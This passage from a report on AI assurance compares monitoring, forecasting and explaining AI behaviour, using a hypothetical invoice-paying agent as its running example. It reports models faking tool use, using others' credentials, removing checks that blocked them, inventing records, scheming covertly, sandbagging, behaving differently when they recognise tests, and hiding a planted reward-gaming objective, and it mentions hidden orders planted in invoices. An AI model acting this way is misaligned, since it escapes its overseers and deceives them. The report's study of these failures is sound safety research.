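How urgent this is depends on whether *latent reasoning* will take over, where a model carries out long stretches of reasoning in its activations without putting them into words. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about this. They also disagreed about how far models will come to think in concepts that people do not have, which would make activations harder to interpret too, and about whether models trained to be more open would stay that way in real use. A developer that expects latent reasoning to arrive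 soon has good reason to invest in activation monitors now, while one that expects models to keep reasoning in text can gain more, for the moment, from protecting that text.

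## Predictability: knowing beforehand what a system will do

A forecaster doesn't have a monitor's record of the agent's work, so she must rely on what she knows about the system and the conditions it will meet. How accurate she can be depends heavily on which of four things she is forecasting.

| Target | In chess | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Which move the engine will play | Which tool the agent will call next |
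| The final outcome | Who will win the game | Whether the agent will settle all of the month's invoices |
| Success or safety on a given task | Whether the engine will solve this puzzle | Whether the agent will pay this invoice properly |
| The abilities of a model not yet trained | How strong next year's engine will be | Whether next year's model could negotiate with suppliers |

### The chess engine

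In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee all its moves could have played just as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so they could not have foreseen them all, but they knew that it was searching for a win and that it searched well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this idea, which comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more capable, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

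The article adds a thought experiment in which a player writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player has the same expectations about each opponent's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she has probably missed something that makes it a good move, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance.

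This reasoning carries over to AI agents only in part. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas the developer of a language model trains it and then has to find out what it tends to do. A forecast of the outcome also leaves the route open. The finance manager can be fairly sure that a capable agent will clear the month's invoices, but she wants to know whether it will wait for approvals on the way. (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has offered a proof that people cannot predict a smarter system's actions, but even a sound proof of that would leave many outcomes predictable.)

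Arbital allows one exception, for very simple, closed settings where people may already know the best play, as they do in noughts and crosses. In such a setting, even a perfect player's moves would not surprise them. A firm can sometimes make its agent more predictable in this way by narrowing what the agent can do.

### A second model that forecasts the first

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a formal account that covers every target except the next action. In this account, a base system does the work, and a separate predictor forecasts a *validity indicator*, *V*, which is a measurable feature of the outcome, such as whether a payment was proper. The predictor does not forecast the output itself, so it could estimate a 3 per cent chance of an unapproved payment without being able to predict what the agent will write to a supplier.

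In the simplest version, an instance *i* (an invoice), a system *s* and a user *u* come together and produce a result *v*. The unpredictability of the whole is

*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)],

where *p̂* is a predictor, *S* is a penalty for the gap between its forecast and the result, and E is the average over all the cases that arise. The minimum runs over every predictor that someone could build within a given budget of data, computing power and so on. *Q* is therefore the average penalty that the best affordable predictor still pays.

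A common penalty is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). If a forecaster gives a payment a 90 per cent chance of being proper, the penalty is 0.01 if it is proper and 0.81 if it isn't.

Simple predictors with one input can forecast only two of the paper's six imaginary cars well, and those with two inputs can forecast four. The last two may look random only because nobody has found the right inputs yet.

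Some of the penalty may be impossible to remove. Language models usually pick each text fragment partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to different results. If the agent pays a certain invoice at once in 70 per cent of runs, a forecaster who knows that exact figure has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One who knows nothing about the agent and always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Studying the agent can reduce the 0.04 difference, which comes from ignorance, but not the 0.21, which comes from the sampling. The developer can remove the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely fragment. The agent would then handle the invoice the same way every time, but the manager still might not know how until she ran it.

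A low *Q* is not enough to make a system good, since a car that crashes on every journey is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore weighs predictability against performance, and proposes looking for a system's *validity envelope*, the range of conditions in which people can reliably forecast that it will work. An unreliable agent can still be useful if the firm uses it only within that range.

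The paper also separates this work from explainable AI, which looks for what led to a decision, and from interpretable AI, which tries to map how a system turns inputs into outputs. A predictor needs neither an explanation nor such a map, and it can use facts that the base system never sees, such as how other systems did on the same task. A system can also be easy to explain while its failures are hard to predict. An agent that pays every invoice is easy to understand, but to forecast which of its payments will be improper, the manager has to work out for herself which invoices lack approval.

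### Abilities of models not yet trained

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *scaling laws* for language models. They found that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, follows a power law, falling as developers add computing power, data or parameters. In their fit the exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes such laws as highly predictive of loss.

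But customers care about tasks, and task scores changed less smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, where small models score close to zero on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the jump. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks.

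Copying a ten-digit account number shows how this can happen. If a model gets each digit right with probability *q*, it copies the full number correctly with probability *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the probability of copying the full number correctly rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. Someone who checked only full numbers would have seen a sudden new ability, even though accuracy on single digits had improved steadily.

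Schaeffer's argument explains the apparent suddenness, but it doesn't fully solve the forecaster's problem. A payment still fails if the account number is only almost correct, and for a more complicated ability, nobody may know beforehand which smooth measure to track. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also warns that researchers may keep changing the variables they study until they find some that look predictable.

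Expert judgement has not reliably filled the gap. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, forecasters with strong records gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in AI gave about 9 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

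### Success on a single task

Forecasts about a particular task can draw on an existing system's record. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports one experiment on a competition in which agents looked for rewards in a simulated arena. Researchers tried to predict whether a given agent would succeed at a given task, with these average Brier scores:

- Always predicting the most common result scored 0.453.
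- Using the average success rate of all agents scored 0.248.
- Using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176.
- Adding the size of the reward, its distance and its position scored 0.154.

Knowing which agent was at work helped a lot, and adding three facts about the task gave a small further improvement. A model that used every recorded feature of the task did only slightly better than that, at 0.148.

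In another experiment, researchers tried to predict when GPT-3, an early language model, would fail at reformatting data. They trained a small predictor on past results and rejected any task to which it gave less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide, but using it meant running GPT-3 first. The later training that makes models more helpful can also make their stated confidence less accurate.

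People can also judge how hard a question is, and their ratings are a good guide to whether a language model will get it right. However, they make poor use of this when they look for errors in the model's answers.

More recent work tries to describe tasks in a way that carries over to new ones. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published ADeLe, a method that rates each task on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it demands. It compares these ratings with a profile of what a model can handle to predict whether the model will succeed. ADeLe predicted success better than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task that were new to the predictor.

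All these methods work best when failures are common enough to learn from. The payment agent breaks its rule once in a thousand payments, so always predicting "no breach" gives a near-perfect Brier score of 0.001 but doesn't help the manager.

### How often harm will occur

Developers often try to forecast how frequently a model will misbehave instead of predicting individual cases. The most thorough public test is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then used another model to count the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and counted again in real traffic after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series.

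Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent.

These results are good, with two reservations. First, the simulation often did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, though in 8 of the 11 where the rate really changed. Second, it badly underestimated "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams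 and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which better engineering might remove.

Rare harms are harder to predict because a test may contain none. If a failure never occurs in a million simulated conversations, the test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3 in a million. A rate of 3 in a million would still produce about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

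*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A query's *elicitation probability*, *p*, is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a small *p* can pass a test nearly every time. As researchers try more queries, the highest *p* they find tends to rise, and −log *p* for that query shrinks roughly as a power law in the number of queries.

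Suppose the riskiest of 100 test invoices has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unapproved payment, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If *p* is that chance, −log₁₀ *p* falls from 4 to 3, so a tenfold increase in invoices multiplies it by 0.75. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 invoices and about 1.69 for 100,000, which means the riskiest of 100,000 invoices would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing a breach. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values, not just two points.

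Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The simulated deployments contained at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much.

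The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. It allows for more queries in real use than in testing, but not for different kinds of queries. Attackers who study the model and change their approach break this assumption, as do ordinary users who find new uses for the model.

Later work has concentrated on the randomness in the model's own answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6 per cent on the first test but 63.9 per cent on the second, so the first test, which is the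 usual kind, did not show a difference between the two models that the second did.

Asking a model every question 10,000 times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, they count that answer as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no cases. Other researchers are studying even lower probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with those between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

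Better sampling measures a model's randomness more precisely, but it doesn't show which requests the model will receive. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of resources, and found that the estimates depended heavily on the assumed mix of prompts. A figure such as "one in a million" therefore means little without a description of the prompts it is based on.

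### Surprises

Forecasting how often a model will do something requires knowing which behaviours to count, and some of the most important discoveries have been of behaviours nobody had thought to list. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, about a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were harmful or hostile. This effect became known as *emergent misalignment*.

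The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the real one highly surprising. Now that the effect is known, a developer who trains a model on flawed code has good reason to test for it.

Williams and colleagues offer some evidence that a broad search can find new behaviours before release. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran an automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model without specifying what to look for, and the audit found the behaviour. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. Engineers can sometimes prove that a fault in a simple machine is predictable by listing all the machine's possible states, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

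Developers sometimes discover unexpected behaviour only when a system is in use. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model for long tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures into new tests. It concluded that tests should match real use in both the kinds of task and their length. Better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, but the company could write the tests only after the incidents had happened.

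### When the model recognises the test

Any forecast based on a test assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. This can affect release decisions at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all tie them to risk thresholds that depend on tests, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out.

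In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a rule against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced scheming, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement would persist outside the tests.

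In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations. Anthropic said the model had often noted that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment at all for the same reason.

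Figures for evaluation awareness vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs, and it labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from traditional tests and 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Smaller models are worse at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models did better than chance, and that the best did only moderately better.

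A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 wrote during the runs that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of such tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A model may also register that it is being tested without writing this down. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic read Claude Mythos Preview's activations and judged that, in about 29 per cent of the records from its main behavioural tests, the model had privately considered that it might be in a test.

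Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI found that models from o3 onwards reasoned more about how someone might grade or oversee them as ordinary capabilities training went on. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that leading Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

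Forecasters care most about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and in which direction. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better when they know someone is watching.

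The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When models correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, they succeeded in only 22.8 per cent. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, if recognising a test can either raise or lower a model's score, a forecaster can't correct for it by lowering every score by the same amount.

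A small experiment points in the more familiar direction, with a model behaving better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that two successive versions of a model can respond very differently to the same cue. A correction worked out for one version may therefore be wrong for the next.

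Anthropic also worries about *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might hide a dangerous ability in order to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A forecast based on ability tests would then be too low for dangerous abilities, where an error would matter most.

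More realistic tests help. In Williams's simulated conversations, all three measures of evaluation awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real traffic. Simulating agents is harder because their tools have to give believable replies. OpenAI used one language model to imitate the tools and another to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the first model had access to the original run, the code and records of past tool replies. However, OpenAI expects each new generation of models to detect flaws that the last one missed, so developers will have to keep improving the simulations.

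### What forecasts can deliver

Current methods can estimate how often a system will do something under conditions that someone has defined and sampled. For the payment agent, a useful forecast might read: "On invoices like last quarter's, with this version of the model and these tools, we expect between one and four unapproved payments a month." The firm can compare the forecast with what happens and learn how much to trust the next one. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish such forecasts before release and the results afterwards, which would give outsiders a record to judge.

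Outside researchers can make rougher forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. They have not shown that this works for agents, whose tasks depend much more on tools and files.

The forecast may no longer hold if the firm gives the agent a new tool, starts trading in another country or moves to a new model, because last quarter's invoices may not resemble the ones the agent will now handle. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence of robustness when models gain major new capabilities. Oversampling dangerous situations and then correcting for the skew could improve estimates of rare failures, but not if the old conversations contain nothing that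 would trigger those failures.

Developers can also search for failures under new conditions. In December 2026 OpenAI described using AI agents with large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour in its models. These auditors found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often such misbehaviour happens in real use. The firm could learn from the search that its agent is capable of faking an approval, but not whether to expect this once a year or once a day.

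The firm has to collect new data to get that number for a new use. It could start with a small trial, on invoices where it can recover a wrong payment, and update the forecast as results come in. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers do something similar for whole deployments, by tracking the worst elicitation probability seen so far and using it to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk.

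## Explainability: finding out why a system did it

After a trial on recoverable payments, the firm might know to expect two breaches a month but not what causes them. The manager needs to know the cause before she can choose a repair. Clearer register entries would help if the agent misreads the register, but not if it obeys fraudsters' hidden instructions. For much the same reason, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate challenges. It notes that an opaque system makes failures hard to diagnose.

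### What, how and why

People who ask for an "explainable" system can mean different things. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, links transparency to what happened in the system, explainability to how a decision was made, and interpretability to why it was made. Philosophers often add justification, which concerns whether the decision was a good one.

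| Term | Question | For one unapproved payment |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The agent paid invoice 814 on Tuesday |
| Explainability | How did the system reach the decision? | A line on the invoice changed certain activations, which made "pay" the likeliest next step |
| Interpretability | Why, and what does the decision mean to the user? | The agent took the supplier's text for an order from the manager |
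| Justification | Was it a good decision? | No, because nobody had approved the invoice |

Explainability in the broad sense covers both the "how" and the "why". Justification is separate. An agent may have paid an invoice because it was marked urgent, which would be the true reason but a bad one. An approval in the register would justify the payment even if the agent never opened the register.

Other people define these terms differently. In an earlier draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) based all three of its terms on how people perceive a system, and "interpretability" meant that they could use its output to make a meaningful decision. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their co-authors, quoted by HealthExec, call a model interpretable if it uses a transparent function that people can easily digest. In what they call explainable AI, a black box still makes the decisions, and a second, readable function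 approximates its outputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for the mechanisms inside a network, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. A buyer who reads "interpretable" in a contract should therefore ask which meaning the vendor intends. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may also change.

### Faithful or merely persuasive

An explanation is faithful if the cause it gives produced the behaviour, and persuasive if people believe it. The manager can judge persuasiveness by reading the explanation, but to check faithfulness somebody has to change the stated cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

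Suppose the agent reports that it paid an invoice because the register showed an approval. The firm can run the same invoice again with the approval deleted. If the agent still pays, the approval was not necessary for the payment, and the explanation is in trouble. (A second cause may have taken over once the approval was gone, so a careful tester would remove the candidate causes together as well as one by one.)

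Some well-known explanation methods did badly in tests of this kind. A *saliency map* is meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. Several methods produced maps that looked much the same as before. The maps had been highlighting the edges of objects, which look like sensible evidence to a human whatever the network is doing.

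Developers can also design a system so that explanations of it mislead. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, feed a model many altered copies of an input and fit a simple model to the outputs. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this method, because the altered copies tend to look unlike real data. They built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but used a harmless rule on anything that looked like an altered copy. The tools then mostly reported the harmless rule.

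*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations, although they only approximate a black box's reasoning, can still improve users' working understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. This seems right for ordinary cases, but it is much less reassuring for rare failures. The rule "the agent pays if the register shows an approval" matches the payment agent's behaviour on 1,998 of 2,000 invoices (99.9 per cent), but the two it gets wrong are the two breaches, the only payments the manager wanted to understand.

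How satisfying an explanation feels is also a poor guide to how good it is. Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* cites J. D. Trout's argument that the sense of understanding can come entirely from overconfidence and hindsight. Once people know how something turned out, they settle on a story they might never have come up with beforehand.

### Are explaining and predicting the same thing?

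One influential theory would make explainability and predictability a single problem. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with the particular conditions that came before it. For a breach by the payment agent, the deduction might run:

- *Law:* whenever an invoice contains a hidden order to pay and the agent reads the whole text, the agent pays.
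- *Conditions:* invoice 814 contained such an order, and the agent read the whole text.
- *Event:* the agent paid invoice 814.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must depend on the law, and the premises must be both testable and true. The same deduction would serve as a prediction if someone made it before the payment. The only difference is whether the event or the premises were known first. Philosophers call this idea the *symmetry thesis*. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded from it that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have been the basis of a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed" does not meet this standard, because many cars have blowouts and stay upright.

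As Wesley Salmon points out in his history of the subject, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, the thesis claims that every explanation could have served as a prediction and that every nonstatistical prediction is also an explanation. Critics found counterexamples to both claims.

Michael Scriven used paresis, a form of paralysis that only people with untreated syphilis develop, to argue against the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction. If a patient has paresis, his syphilis explains it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that this patient wouldn't.

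Hempel answered that the infection alone does not explain the paralysis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. Both sides have a point, as the payment agent helps to show. Suppose a hidden order in an invoice raises the chance of an unapproved payment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. A forecaster who sees the order should still predict that no breach will occur. Yet of every 50 breaches on such invoices, only one would have happened anyway, so the order made the difference in about 98 per cent of them. The order explains why these invoices lead to breaches more often than clean ones, but not why the agent paid this one and left alone nineteen others with the same hidden order. If the sampling of text fragments decided that, there may be no further reason to find.

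The claim that predictions are explanations has fared worse. A sharp fall in a barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm, because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Sailors could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the moon long before Newton supplied the connection. Salmon also retells an example from Sylvain Bromberger about a flagpole and its shadow. With the sun at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length

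*s* = *h* / tan θ.

If the sun is at 45 degrees, one can deduce that a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole explains the shadow. One can deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the sun just as strictly, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres tall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Defenders of the deductive theory of explanation found this unhelpful without an account of causation, since they had hoped to explain causes in terms of laws.

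Many forecasts about AI systems, like the barometer's, rely on signs that don't cause what they predict. The manager may find that foreign-currency invoices predict breaches. If this is because foreign suppliers send blurred scans that the agent misreads, converting every invoice to pounds would not prevent any breaches. She could still use currency as an accurate guide to which invoices to check by hand, but to fix the agent, she needs to know about the scans.

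Most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas thinks they overreacted and stopped considering prediction when they wrote about explanation. She proposes a weaker thesis, that a scientific explanation should lead to new, testable predictions even if it could not have predicted the event it explains. If blurred scans cause the breaches, then blurring some clean domestic invoices should produce more breaches, and sharpening the foreign ones should produce fewer. Checking such predictions is a fair test of any explanation of an AI system, and most persuasive but unfaithful explanations would fail it.

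### The argument from medicine

Explanations are often hard to produce, and some people think that evidence of good results matters more. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors could rely on these medicines because experience and trials had shown that they helped.

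London also points out that plausible explanations have hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would reduce the risk of recurrence. Trials later showed that the theory was false. He concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones leads to avoidable deaths. He wants regulators to approve an opaque system only for the particular tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. *The Allure of Simplicity* classes this view as *reliabilism* and describes its rationale as a demand for consistency, meaning that AI models should face the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

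London defends even a neural network that people usually cite as a case against opaque models. The network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about patients' risk under the care they normally received, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. He would restrict the system to the question it has passed a test on.

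His critics reply that the aspirin example counts only against banning opaque systems, not against preferring a system that people understand when there is a choice. They add that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee benefit to patients. Doctors may ignore an opaque system, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, so a slightly less accurate one that they use could do more good. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, disputes the trade-off itself. She argues that readable models often match neural networks when the data come in well-defined fields, such as age or blood pressure. This is useful to hospitals but not much help to the firm, because nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a large language model. Some laws also give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, whatever the balance of benefits.

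The comparison with medicine has another weakness for AI agents. Aspirin stays the same after its trial, whereas developers replace models every few months, users give them tasks that nobody tested, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. An agent that only pays invoices can meet London's condition that systems be approved for specific tasks on good evidence. It is hard to see how a general assistant could, so some knowledge of what causes its behaviour has to make up for the missing trials.

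### Finding causes inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations. Researchers find the units in which the model represents things, trace how those units affect one another, and then change one to see whether the behaviour changes.

The first step is difficult because a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have activations at any one point, so they spread each concept over many numbers. Researchers try to undo this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that rewrites a long list of activations, *h*, as a sum:

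*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations called a *feature*, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both a poor match to *h* and the use of many features at once, so only a few *f* values are nonzero for any piece of text. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "approval" or "urgency", but this guess at its meaning can be wrong.

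Researchers can test a guess about a feature by changing the feature. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect followed. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary use, so researchers also suppress features and check whether the normal behaviour disappears.

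Anthropic's *circuit tracing* work of March 2025 mapped the connections between features inside a model. The researchers built a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku that used about 30 million readable features in place of much of the network's computation. For a given prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer.

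One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas strengthening features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model might instead have memorised the answer as a single fact, so the researchers tested the intermediate step by replacing the Texas features with California features without changing the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". The graph had led to a new prediction of the kind Douglas asks for, and it was correct.

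The researchers were frank about how often this works. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. Even a successful graph leaves a lot out:

- The substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can read.
- The method takes as given where the model directs its *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between parts of the text, and does not explain why it looked there.
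- A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse.

A success rate of a quarter is impressive for a field that studied toy networks a few years earlier, but it is far below what an accident investigator needs. She has to explain a particular accident, and the graph for it may be unreadable.

### An auditing game with a planted objective

In the Dallas example, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. In the same month, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published an experiment in which the investigators did not know what to look for.

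One group trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train models using a *reward model*, an automatic grader that scores answers, and graders have faults that a model can exploit. The group wrote documents describing 52 invented faults, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then taught it to exploit most of the faults. The model also exploited the faults they had left out of this second step, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the grader and not just a list of habits. The group also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

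Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

The result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence for interpretability. The teams with inside access also had the training data, which contained documents describing the faults that the model exploited, so the experiment cannot show how much the activations contributed. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. The teams also knew that there was a hidden objective to find, whereas an auditor would usually have to consider that there might be none.

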